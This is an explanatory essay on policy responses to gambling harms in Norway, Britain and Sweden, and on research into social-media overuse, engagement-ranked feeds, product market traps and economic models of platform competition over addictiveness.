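Norway made the most drastic change to a product. In the early 2000s private firms ran thousands of slot machines in shops and kiosks, with charities sharing the proceeds. Norway stopped the machines from taking banknotes in 2006 and removed them all in July 2007. From late 2008 Norsk Tipping replaced them with fewer terminals, which worked only with a personal card. Players could lose at most 400 kroner a day and 2,200 a month.

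The banknote ban had an effect by itself. Marianne Bang Hansen and Ingeborg Rossow (2010) compared surveys of about 20,000 teenagers a year and found that slot-machine play and gambling problems each fell by roughly a fifth. Ingeborg Lund (2009) found that after the machines were removed, people who used to play them gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems, with little sign that they had moved to other games. Total spending on gambling also fell substantially.

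Removing one gambling product in 2007 probably worked better because few Norwegians could play casino games on their phones then. But problem gambling had risen to 55,000 people by 2019, which shows that the removal did not protect people from the product's later online rivals.

Loss limits work better with a single seller. If a player may lose 1,000 a month at each of five competing sites, they can lose 5,000 in total. Norsk Tipping can count all of a player's losses on one card, and in 2016 it introduced a monthly ceiling across all of its games. Competing firms would need to share data to enforce such a ceiling across all their sites.

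Britain kept its machines but cut the maximum stake. Betting shops had terminals that offered roulette at up to £100 a spin, with a spin every 20 seconds. In April 2019 the government lowered the maximum to £2. The table shows a player's average loss in an hour of continuous play at the highest stake. The 8 per cent house edge for the slot game is an assumption.

| Game on a betting-shop terminal | Highest stake | Time per game | Firm's cut | Average loss per hour |
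|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette before April 2019 | £100 | 20 seconds | 2.7% | £486 |
| Roulette after April 2019 | £2 | 20 seconds | 2.7% | £10 |
| Slot game, before and after | £2 | 2.5 seconds | 8% | £230 |

Revenue from betting-shop machines fell by more than a third in the following year, and bookmakers closed hundreds of shops. Some players moved to the faster slot games on the same terminals, where, as the last row shows, a £2 limit still allows large losses. Two bookmakers immediately launched roulette-like games that accepted stakes of up to £500, but withdrew them within days, after the regulator objected. Online gambling grew that year, but it had already been growing. The pandemic then closed the shops in March 2020, so the limit's longer-run effect on online play is uncertain.

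Britain extended stake limits to online slot games in 2025, capping each spin at £5 from April and at £2 for people aged 18 to 24 from May. In the months that followed, revenue from these games was still higher than a year earlier. Most spins had already been well below £5, so the limit affected few of them, but it may still have helped the people who used to stake more.

Brown and colleagues suggest another kind of product rule, a special tax or ban on parlays. People misjudge parlays more than any other bet, so this would mainly affect bets based on a mistake and leave ordinary bets alone.

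### Self-exclusion and unlicensed sites

A gambler who wants to stop can close an account, but opening another takes minutes. Quitting gambling altogether is hard, and competition between firms makes it harder because there is always another offer. Sweden addresses this with a self-exclusion register, Spelpaus, which lets people block themselves from every licensed gambling site at once. Britain has had a similar system for all licensed online firms since 2020.

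The self-exclusion block covers only licensed firms. Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff (2020) surveyed Swedish online gamblers and found that about four in ten of those who had excluded themselves had gambled anyway. In a survey of Swedes who used unlicensed sites, 23 per cent gave being blocked through Spelpaus as a reason, according to SBC News' *Swedish inspectorate views casino as weakest link of channelisation* (2025). A further 35 per cent thought their chances of winning were better there, and 21 per cent wanted better bonuses. Swedish law allows licensed firms to offer each customer only one bonus, so unlicensed sites compete by offering more.

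Even so, six in ten of the self-excluded people in Håkansson and Widinghoff's survey stayed away from gambling, and some of the others may have gambled less than they would have without the register. But the people whom the register fails are those with the most to lose, and they end up gambling with firms that follow no Swedish rules.

In Focus Gaming News' *1 in 6 Swedes have played online casino games, survey finds*, 65 per cent of casino players said they didn't know how to check for a licence. A licensed firm gains little from being safer if customers can't tell it from an unlicensed one. Blocking suppliers from serving unlicensed sites may work better than informing players. According to Focus Gaming News' *ATG says progress being made against unlicensed gambling in Sweden*, 14 of the 20 most-visited unlicensed sites used the same software platforms as licensed firms, so a regulator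 could make those suppliers choose between the two markets.

How much gambling shifts to illegal sites depends on how it is reduced. In the American experiment, the bonus for betting less cut betting by 34 per cent, and only 4 per cent of that reduction went to illegal sites. This counts against the industry's warning that any restriction will drive customers to the black market. But the figure comes from a single month of self-reports, and people paid to bet less have less reason to look for another site than people shut out of their usual sites.

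American bettors now also have a legal way to avoid state rules. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket let people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. They operate in all 50 states because federal law treats them as financial exchanges. Sports account for 89 per cent of Kalshi's fee revenue. The two firms handled $61 billion of trades in the first four months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. If a state taxed parlays or capped stakes at its sportsbooks today, the tax or cap would not apply to these markets.

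## Social media use that people would not choose in advance or together

Researchers can see gamblers' losses in bank records. Social media is free, so users mostly risk losing time, and no record shows whether an hour on Instagram was well spent. Researchers have therefore paid people to use social media less, let them lock themselves out of it, and asked how much money they would need to leave it. The results suggest that many adults use it more than they would choose in advance. Many American students would also prefer that nobody around them used it.

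### How a feed learns from impulsive choices

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. Their software estimates how likely a user is to click on each post, reply to it or keep watching, and puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's system used ten such predictions, including whether the user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

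Users can linger on a video without deliberately choosing to. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching some videos for longer was enough to lead users to more niche content. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that likes and shares, which users think of as ways to tune the feed, had very little influence on later recommendations.

This kind of ranking treats what people do as what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or is hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

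In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item in the feed has a chance p of hooking the impulsive side, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item there is a chance q that its interest continues. Every item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. The average length of a visit, T, and the average net benefit to the reflective side, S, are then

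T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items they scroll through after they would have liked to stop, which bring no value and each leave the user worse off by W. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user wants ten items per visit on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table compares two changes a platform might make.

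| Feed | Items the user wanted | Unwanted extra items | Length of visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| More moreish content (p = 5/6) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The platform sees visits lengthen from 10 items to 15 in both cases, but one change raises the user's benefit by half and the other reduces it to zero. If the content became any more moreish, the user would be worse off visiting and would stop, even though each earlier increase had raised engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

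Moreish content isn't always bad, because what hooks people can also be enjoyable. Suppose v rises by 0.4 times p. The user then benefits most when p is 0.5, with visits of 11 items and a benefit of 6. A platform that maximises engagement raises p to almost 0.9, where visits average between 18 and 19 items and the benefit is again zero.

The platform in the model wants to please its users but misreads their preferences, so all of this can happen without a greedy platform. Users know what a visit is worth to them on average and can stay away without penalty, so foresight and exit both hold. Here, these two conditions guarantee only that visiting is no worse for the user than not visiting.

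A better alternative would protect users more. If it raised W from 1 to 1.2, the platform could keep the user for at most 2.5 unwanted items per visit instead of 5. A rival feed tuned the same way would not raise W, because visiting it would be worth no more to the user than the other uses of their time.

The model shows what could happen, and real platforms may resemble some rows of the table more than others. It also leaves out habit, because past visits in the model don't change what users want later.

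### Feeds ranked by what users say they want

Researchers can find out which kind of engagement a platform is getting by asking users about individual posts. Milli and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw them all in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

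Users rated the engagement feed slightly higher than the chronological feed overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. A standard deviation measures how much the ratings vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small. The political tweets in the engagement feed were much angrier, and the feed as a whole left users feeling worse about the other political side.

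So engagement ranking did not fill the feed with things people disliked. But Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, and a difference of 0.06 in how much they valued the tweets seems too small to explain the increase.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so stated preferences have their own faults. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, while a platform could search millions for civil ones.

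Smaller studies also found a gap between what people engage with and what they endorse. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When participants assembled a feed for an imaginary user, they picked better sources and found the result more satisfying than an engagement-maximising feed. The researchers had screened out four people who showed no gap, so the study can't show how common the gap is. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people rank posts by values they chose, in experiments with 141 and 250 participants, and these feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones.

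A platform that acted on such wishes would probably lose viewing time. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that when Meta tested partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. A firm that makes its money from advertising has little reason to make that change, even if its users would welcome it.

### The digital addiction experiment

Ratings of tweets don't measure how much time people would rather have spent elsewhere. The best evidence on that comes from a study of 1,933 American adults whose Android phone use was recorded by an app between March and July 2020. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems, and measures the two separately. It focuses on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up an average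 of 153 minutes of participants' day.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use of these apps over three weeks, up to $150 in total. Compared with people who had no bonus, they cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. They therefore valued a large part of their time on the apps at less than $2.50 an hour.

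Part of the fall persisted after the payments ended. The bonus group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. Using the apps less for a while had made it easier to keep using them less, as one would expect of a habit.

Participants had predicted this persistence quite accurately, but they did not act on it. They knew about the bonus three weeks before it started. People as forward-looking as Becker and Murphy's rational smoker would have begun cutting down at once, by about 16 minutes a day according to the researchers' model. In the second half of the notice period, participants cut their use by about 2 minutes a day. The mothers in Gruber and Köszegi's birth records, by contrast, did smoke less ahead of a tax rise. Social media users seem to know that they are forming a habit but to ignore it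 when they pick up the phone, so being able to predict their use in a survey may give them little protection.

The researchers measured self-control by giving a random 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most participants could not override it immediately. Limits were optional, but 78 per cent still had limits tight enough to restrict their use in the last three weeks of the study. The tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, which makes sense only if they expected to want help limiting their use.

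This effect is much larger than the 3 per cent that American sports bettors' own limits would have achieved. The surveys walked participants through setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal, and the researchers think merely offering the tool would have done less. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone. The results also don't settle whether firms can sell such tools, and only 5 per cent of the people first surveyed already used an app to limit their phone use.

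Participants without the bonus or the limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. They were aware of their self-control problem but slightly underestimated it.

### From 16 per cent to 31 per cent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the use they studied, about twice the effect of the limits. The estimate is larger because use is habit-forming. Giving in to temptation today increases the desire for more tomorrow, and a three-month experiment captures only part of this effect.

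"Digital Addiction" represents past use as a stock, as Gruber and Köszegi's model of smoking does. The fading of the bonus effect implied that about 0.3 of the stock survives from one three-week period to the next, and that each unit of stock adds 1.15 units of use. If use stays steady, the stock settles at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, times use. Habit then accounts for 1.15 × 0.43, or about 0.49, of every minute, so anything that directly adds one minute eventually adds 1/(1 − 0.49), or nearly two. The limits removed 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks. Doubling that gives 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of the 153 minutes of daily use.

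The 16 per cent was measured, while the 31 per cent depends on the model. If habit worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown as the old habit faded, but it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to keep to their limits. On the other hand, they assumed that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely, and most of their alternative calculations gave larger effects.

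People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

The data are now old for this subject. They come from the first months of the pandemic, when 88 per cent of participants said they were using their phones more, and predate the spread of short videos across the platforms. TikTok was not among the six apps studied. The participants had answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and were 34 years old on average, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about children. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble American adults, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew.

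### A small loss beside a large benefit

Overuse can take up a lot of time but do the user little harm, because the extra minutes are the ones that matter least. Allcott and colleagues estimate that temptation makes an hour on these apps seem worth $1.09 more than it does in advance. The loss on the 24 extra minutes a day therefore ranges from almost nothing for the least regretted minute to a rate of $1.09 an hour for the most regretted. The average is half of $1.09 an hour, which over 24 minutes comes to about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks.

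For 254 million American users, that comes to about $20.3 billion a year. The brief compares this with estimates that each large platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, which is what the product is worth to its users beyond what they pay. On these figures, people use social media too much but still gain a great deal from it.

The estimate of the loss is probably too low, even on its own assumptions. In the model, someone with twice the temptation overuses the apps by twice as much and regrets the average extra minute twice as much, so they lose four times as much. A calculation for the average user misses most of what the heaviest users lose. It also leaves out the long-run effects of habit, and the researchers don't know whether these would raise or lower the total.

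The surplus figures have problems too, because they are usually based on how much money people want for giving up a platform, and that amount can change once people have tried going without it.

### What happens when people leave

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had a randomly chosen group of Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported somewhat higher wellbeing. They still used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

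People who had left Facebook also valued it less than people who had not, so estimates of surplus based on current users' valuations may be too high. Even the lower valuations implied a substantial surplus, according to an earlier summary by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues.

A much larger study followed before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid some users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one. On an index of happiness, anxiety and depression, people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than those who left for one. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting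 for the many other outcomes tested.

These gains are small. A rise of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the range past about 2 in every 100 people, and the average psychological treatment has more than four times the effect. The gains seemed concentrated among people over 35 for Facebook and women under 25 for Instagram, though the researchers had not planned those comparisons. Meta was a partner in the study and supplied data, but the outside academics had final control over the analysis and the text.

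The most relevant evidence for competition is the 2020 phone records, which show that people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it that way. People could therefore leave a platform when paid to, but their attention mainly moved to other apps. Since the Instagram group gained no time offline, any improvement in their mood must have come mostly from differences between Instagram and the apps that replaced it.

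In both experiments, people left while most of their friends stayed. Someone who quits alone escapes the feed but misses the party invitations, jokes and news about friends that still circulate on it, so the results can't show how people would feel if everyone left at once.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth describe an experiment they designed to separate these two situations. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram. The researchers told the students that a payment would later be drawn at random and offered only to those whose answers suggested they would accept it. A student who exaggerated therefore risked missing a payment worth having.

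The researchers first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. TikTok users wanted $55 on average, and about nine in ten users put a positive value on staying.

Students then learnt that the researchers would also ask all the other participants at their university to deactivate, some of whom presumably would. TikTok users now wanted only $39 to deactivate. Like a telephone or a payment service, an app is worth less to people when fewer of their friends use it.

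The last question was about switching the app off for every participant at the university, including the student answering. TikTok users no longer wanted money to accept this and would, on average, pay $24 to make it happen.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users want to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users want when researchers also ask the others to leave | $39 | $37 |
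| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |
| Share of users who put a negative value on the app's presence | 60% | 46% |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which many people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer it did not exist. Non-users wanted the apps gone even more than users did, with 83 per cent willing to pay something for a campus without TikTok and 56 per cent for one without Instagram.

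The standard measure of consumer surplus does not detect this trap because it holds other people's use fixed. Suppose a typical user values a campus without TikTok at zero. The $24 means that they value being on TikTok along with everyone else at −$24. The $55 means that they value being the only one off it $55 lower, at −$79. The standard measure counts that $55 difference as a benefit, even though the user is $24 worse off than if the app had never reached the campus. For Instagram, the corresponding values are −$6 for using it and −$53 for being left out. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports that both platforms produced positive welfare by the standard measure, but negative welfare once the measure included the effect on people who stay off.

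The researchers used a maps app as a comparison because students are unlikely to feel left out when classmates use one. Only 5 per cent of students said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 per cent for TikTok and 58 per cent for Instagram. Fear of missing out was the most common main reason users gave for staying on an app they would prefer did not exist, cited by 76 per cent of these Instagram users and 40 per cent of these TikTok users.

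The answers are not fully consistent. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, although 60 per cent put a negative value on having it on campus. A month's break shared with classmates may appeal to people who would not want the app abolished. The pattern is reversed for Instagram, as 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without it and 46 per cent put a negative value on it. The choices with money at stake deserve more weight, but they concern a short break on a single campus. Some students may also have been willing to pay because they thought the break would benefit their classmates.

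College students care more than most people about what their friends are doing, so the amounts would probably be smaller for older adults. Some of the researchers also founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take time off social media together, which gives them a commercial interest in the idea. Even so, the difference between wanting $55 and paying $24 is too large for modest errors to explain.

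A firm can normally win customers only by making its product more attractive, but in a trap it can also gain by making life worse for people who stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that people without an account can't see comments on TikTok videos or full threads on X. They doubt that splitting the market among more platforms would by itself relieve the pressure, since a student might then feel obliged to keep up with all of them.

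Self-imposed limits don't help here either. A student who stays on TikTok for fear of missing out isn't failing at self-control, because they would be worse off if they were the only one to leave. The two problems can also make each other worse. If one person overuses an app out of habit, their friends find it a little harder to stay away.

### Whether feeds change users' standards

People who scroll out of habit, temptation or fear of missing out can still recognise that they wasted an evening. More than half of the participants in the digital addiction experiment said they used their phones too much, so they met the recognition condition. A change in users' standards for how much use is too much would be harder to detect, because they would apply the new standards when asked about their ideal screen time.

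An experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, comes closest to testing for this. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement and another showed the newest first. The third reduced the influence of extreme users and made toxic posts less likely to appear.

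Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed raised the amount of moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Its users also came to underestimate how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, which could in time affect the users' own standards. But the engagement feed did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

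After the election, people with the engagement feed also enjoyed Bluesky less than people with the redesigned one. If eight weeks of outrage had made them prefer outrage, they would probably have enjoyed it more. This is evidence against a quick change in standards, at least among Bluesky's mostly left-leaning users. It is weaker evidence about slow change, because many participants had probably used other engagement-ranked feeds for years before the experiment.

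Studies of political attitudes support the same conclusion. Milli and colleagues cite work by Andrew Guess and others, who altered the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on how users felt about the other political side. Such experiments can't detect changes caused by a ranking system altering what everybody posts.

Other findings could reflect a change in users' standards, but they have simpler explanations. People valued Facebook less after four weeks without it. Their earlier standards may have returned, but they may just have learnt that life without it was fine, or lost the habit. Among TikTok users, 33 per cent wanted a world without TikTok, compared with 57 per cent of students in general. The app may have changed users' minds, or people who already liked it may have been more likely to join. There was almost no such gap for Instagram.

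TikTok users' likes are just as hard to interpret. *Counting How the Seconds Count* found that the videos people saw before liking a video were more similar to it than the videos they saw afterwards. Seeing many videos of one type may lead people to like that type, or the recommendation system may try something new after each like.

A more direct test would be to have people rate the same posts before and after several months with a randomly assigned feed, and again after a long break. If their ratings moved towards what the feed had shown them and stayed there, habit and temptation would be poor explanations for the change. The test would work best on people who had never used a feed, but there are few such adults under 40.

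## The contest for attention: when a rival makes feeds more addictive

People who stopped using Facebook or Instagram as part of an experiment spent most of the time they saved on other apps. Social media companies therefore compete for many of the same hours. A company can win more of those hours by making its service better or by making it harder to stop using. Two economic models help explain when competition encourages companies to make their services harder to stop using, and the spread of short video after TikTok's arrival provides a partial test of them.

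### Worse to join, harder to put down

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model free platforms that each choose how addictive to be. A user then decides which ones to join and divides limited attention among them. Each platform earns advertising revenue in proportion to the attention it gets. Making a platform more addictive lowers the value of joining it but makes each additional minute on it more attractive. Intrusive notifications and endless scrolling might have these effects.

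A habit that builds up tolerance is another example. If a is the attention the user gives a platform and d is its addictiveness, the user's benefit could be

u = 1 − e^−(a − d).

The first d units of attention only bring the user up to zero. One unit of attention is worth 0.63 on a gentle platform, where d is 0, and 0.39 on an addictive one, where d is 0.5. But a second unit adds 0.23 on the gentle platform and 0.38 on the addictive one.

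Suppose the user has 2 units of attention and no other use for them. A single platform gets both units even if d is 0, so it gains nothing by being addictive. Ichihashi and Kim assume that a platform with nothing to gain does what suits the user, and it would make the same choice if addictive features cost a little to build. The user gets 1 − e^−2, or about 0.865.

When there are two platforms and both are gentle, the user gives each 1 unit of attention and gets a total benefit of 1.264, because two services offer more variety than one. But each platform can now take attention from the other. The user divides attention so that the last minute is worth the same on both. If one platform raises its d to 0.2, it therefore gets 1.1 units and its rival gets 0.9. The user's total benefit falls to 1.187, but using only the gentle platform would give just 0.865, so the user keeps both. If the rival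 also raises its d to 0.2, each platform gets 1 unit again and the user's total benefit falls to 1.101.

This continues until the user is ready to drop one of them. At that point, using both platforms is worth no more than using one:

2(1 − e^−(1 − d)) = 1 − e^−(2 − d).

Solving this gives a d of about 0.51 and a benefit of about 0.775. If one platform raised d to 0.6, the user would get a benefit of 0.718 from using both platforms and 0.775 from using only the other, so they would delete the more addictive one.

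So the user is worse off with two platforms than with one, despite the extra variety. The platforms don't gain attention by competing either, since each still has 1 unit. Ichihashi and Kim compare the result to the overuse of a shared resource, such as a fishery, though users, unlike fish, can leave.

A rival also protects the user by giving them a better alternative if they leave. With only one platform, a user who leaves gets nothing, so a monopolist with a reason to be addictive could raise d as far as 2. With two platforms, neither can raise d above 0.51.

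This user knows how addictive each platform is and can leave without penalty, so the foresight and exit conditions both hold. The reward condition fails because a platform that became less addictive would keep its user but lose attention to its rival. It would lose attention because people can use several platforms at once. If the user could join only one, the platforms would have to compete to be chosen, and both would set d at 0.

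### When a rival helps

Most people have other uses for their time. Suppose the user now gives up sleep, work or company worth 0.5 for each unit of attention. A single gentle platform would get only 0.69 units, because any further use would be worth less to the user than what they give up. If the user has more attention than that to give, a monopolist has a reason to make its feed addictive.

| Most attention the user can give | One platform: addictiveness | One platform: user's benefit | Two platforms: addictiveness | Two platforms: user's benefit |
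|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.090 | 0.107 |
| 1.00 | 0.307 | 0 | 0.163 | 0.072 |

In the first row, attention is scarce. The monopolist already gets all of it, and a rival makes things worse. In the second row, the monopolist raises d until the user spends the whole unit and gets no net benefit. A rival limits this, because the user could drop either platform and still have the other.

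The advantage disappears again once the user has 2 units or more. The two platforms then no longer compete for the same minutes, and each behaves like a monopolist. Adding platforms has much the same effect as making attention scarcer, and with enough platforms, competition harms the user.

If addictive features cost enough to build, competition makes platforms more addictive no matter how much attention users have, because a monopolist would not pay for features that mainly win attention from rivals. All the platforms would then profit from agreeing to limit these features, much as cigarette makers seem to have profited when their television advertising ended.

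### What a price or a time limit changes

Suppose that both platforms in the original example, where the user has 2 units of attention and no other use for them, charge a subscription and earn nothing from attention. Neither has any reason to be addictive, so together they are worth 1.264 to the user. But each can charge what it adds to the other, 1.264 − 0.865, or about 0.40. After paying both, the user keeps 0.465, less than the 0.775 from two free, addictive platforms.

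Gentler products can therefore leave users worse off if the firms capture the gain. In *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging* (2023), Bhargava also modelled a paid service that avoids addictive design. In the model, this service could compete with a free one under standard conditions but would struggle if people wanted to use the service that others used.

A limit on total use can help even when two platforms compete. In the table, reducing the user's available attention from 1 to 0.69 raises the benefit with two platforms from 0.072 to 0.107, because the platforms then gain less from being addictive. They can still take attention from each other, so some addictiveness remains. Ichihashi and Kim show that a suitable limit on each platform separately would remove it.

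Limits can also leave the user worse off. If the user has no better use for the time, cutting the available attention from 2 to 1 lowers d from 0.51 to 0.17 but also lowers the user's benefit from 0.775 to 0.565.

A user can't get a less addictive feed by limiting their own use, because one person's limit doesn't change how a platform treats everyone. In the model, nobody adopts such a limit, even when everyone would gain if all users did. Real users may still want limits to deal with temptation, as participants in the digital addiction experiment did.

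### A dominant platform and naive users

*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that every user foresees the harm. In its model, two platforms each choose the share h of their feeds to fill with harmful content, which holds users' attention for longer but leaves them worse off. One platform is dominant, meaning that users would prefer it to the other if both had the same share of harmful content.

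Each user joins one platform. Sophisticated users, whom Banchio and colleagues call rational, consider the harm when they choose. Naive users ignore it, perhaps because the enjoyment is immediate and the harm builds up slowly.

In one of the paper's examples, a user spends 6 + 2h units of time on the dominant platform and gets a true benefit of 10 − 15h + h², where h is the harmful share of the feed. Going from a feed with no harmful content to an entirely harmful one raises the time spent from 6 units to 8 and lowers the true benefit from 10 to −4.

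Without a rival, sophisticated users stay until the harmful share passes 70 per cent, where their benefit reaches zero. A rival with weaker technology can offer them a benefit of at most 3.25, by showing no harmful content. The dominant platform then has to cut its harmful share to 46 per cent to be sure of keeping them.

The table shows how much time the dominant platform gets from 100 users under each strategy, and how its choice affects a naive user.

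| Sophisticated users per 100 | Time from naive users alone, entirely harmful feed | Time from everyone, no rival | Time from everyone, with a rival | Naive user's benefit, no rival | Naive user's benefit, with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 760 | 740 | 693 | −4 | −4 |
| 10 | 720 | 740 | 693 | 0 | about −3.8 |
| 20 | 640 | 740 | 693 | 0 | 3.25 |

If 5 in 100 users are sophisticated, competition leaves users no better off. With or without a rival, the dominant platform gives up on attracting those 5 and shows the other 95 an entirely harmful feed. The rival attracts the 5, but because they have no better alternative, it adds harmful content until they get no benefit from using it.

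With 10, competition does harm. A monopolist would keep everyone by holding the harmful share at 70 per cent. When there is a rival, keeping the sophisticated users yields only 693, less than the 720 available from naive users alone. The dominant platform still cuts the harmful share occasionally to win the sophisticated users back, but on these numbers it shows an entirely harmful feed about 95 per cent of the time.

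With 20, competition helps. The dominant platform wants to keep everyone, so the rival forces it to reduce the harmful share from 70 to 46 per cent. Naive users benefit too, because they see the same feed.

### Why awareness and competition policy depend on each other

A regulator might try to help the smaller platform, for example by letting users take their data with them. When 5 in 100 users are sophisticated, this helps nobody, because a better rival can show its users more harmful content before they leave, and naive users stay where they are.

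With 10, the result depends on how strong the rival becomes. A rival weaker than the one in the table could push the dominant platform's harmful share down to 60 per cent. If the rival then improved a little more, the dominant platform would no longer benefit from keeping everyone, and the average harmful share would jump to more than 90 per cent.

Campaigns that make users more aware of the harm also achieve more when there is a rival. If a campaign raises the number of sophisticated users from 5 to 20, a naive user's benefit rises from −4 to 3.25 with a rival but only to 0 without one.

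The improvement may not last, because everyone now joins the dominant platform. A rival without users may close if it has costs to cover, and the dominant platform can then go back to a feed with 70 per cent harmful content. A limit on harmful content would reduce this danger. Banchio and colleagues also show that two equally good platforms could both offer a feed with no harmful content if enough users were sophisticated.

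They suggest that Instagram and TikTok, with their young users, may be in the range where competition doesn't help. They see X and its newer rivals, Threads and Bluesky, as a market where some users who care more about harm have moved away. They offer these as illustrations, since they have not yet measured how many users are naive.

The evidence that people predict their screen time fairly accurately doesn't provide that number, because they could still misjudge the effects of that time, as sports bettors misjudged their losses.

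### Tastes that change with use

Neither model allows platforms to change what users value. Ichihashi and Kim offer an interpretation based on habit, in which past use raises the amount a person needs, but the user foresees this before joining. Banchio and colleagues assume that users never switch between naive and sophisticated, and they leave to future research any biases that platform design creates.

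Such changes could alter the results. Suppose 20 of every 100 users in a market are sophisticated, and a year of the dominant platform's feed makes half of those 20 naive. The market then moves from the last row of the table to the middle one, where competition does harm instead of helping. The distorted view of social norms in the Bluesky experiment may be a first step towards this.

A user might also come to like the content that the model counts as harmful. The −4 would then be the user's judgement in advance, and their later judgement might be positive.

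The models also account for social pressure only in part. Ichihashi and Kim model a single user, which leaves out the influence of other users. Banchio and colleagues find that their main conclusions still hold if a platform improves as more people join. In a product market trap, staying off the platform also becomes worse as others join, so platforms can harm users more before they leave.

### Short video after TikTok

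TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed of short videos, mostly from strangers, that its software picked to match each user's interests. Until then, Facebook and Instagram had mainly shown posts from friends. The best account of what followed is *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in an antitrust case against Meta, which owns both apps.

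Young American adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread. Meta responded by adding a similar feature, Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. YouTube added its own version, Shorts. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three products were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". By January 2025, Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at content from friends.

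This looks like a contest for attention, although TikTok was not the only cause. Mobile networks and recommendation software had also improved, and people were sharing less with their friends.

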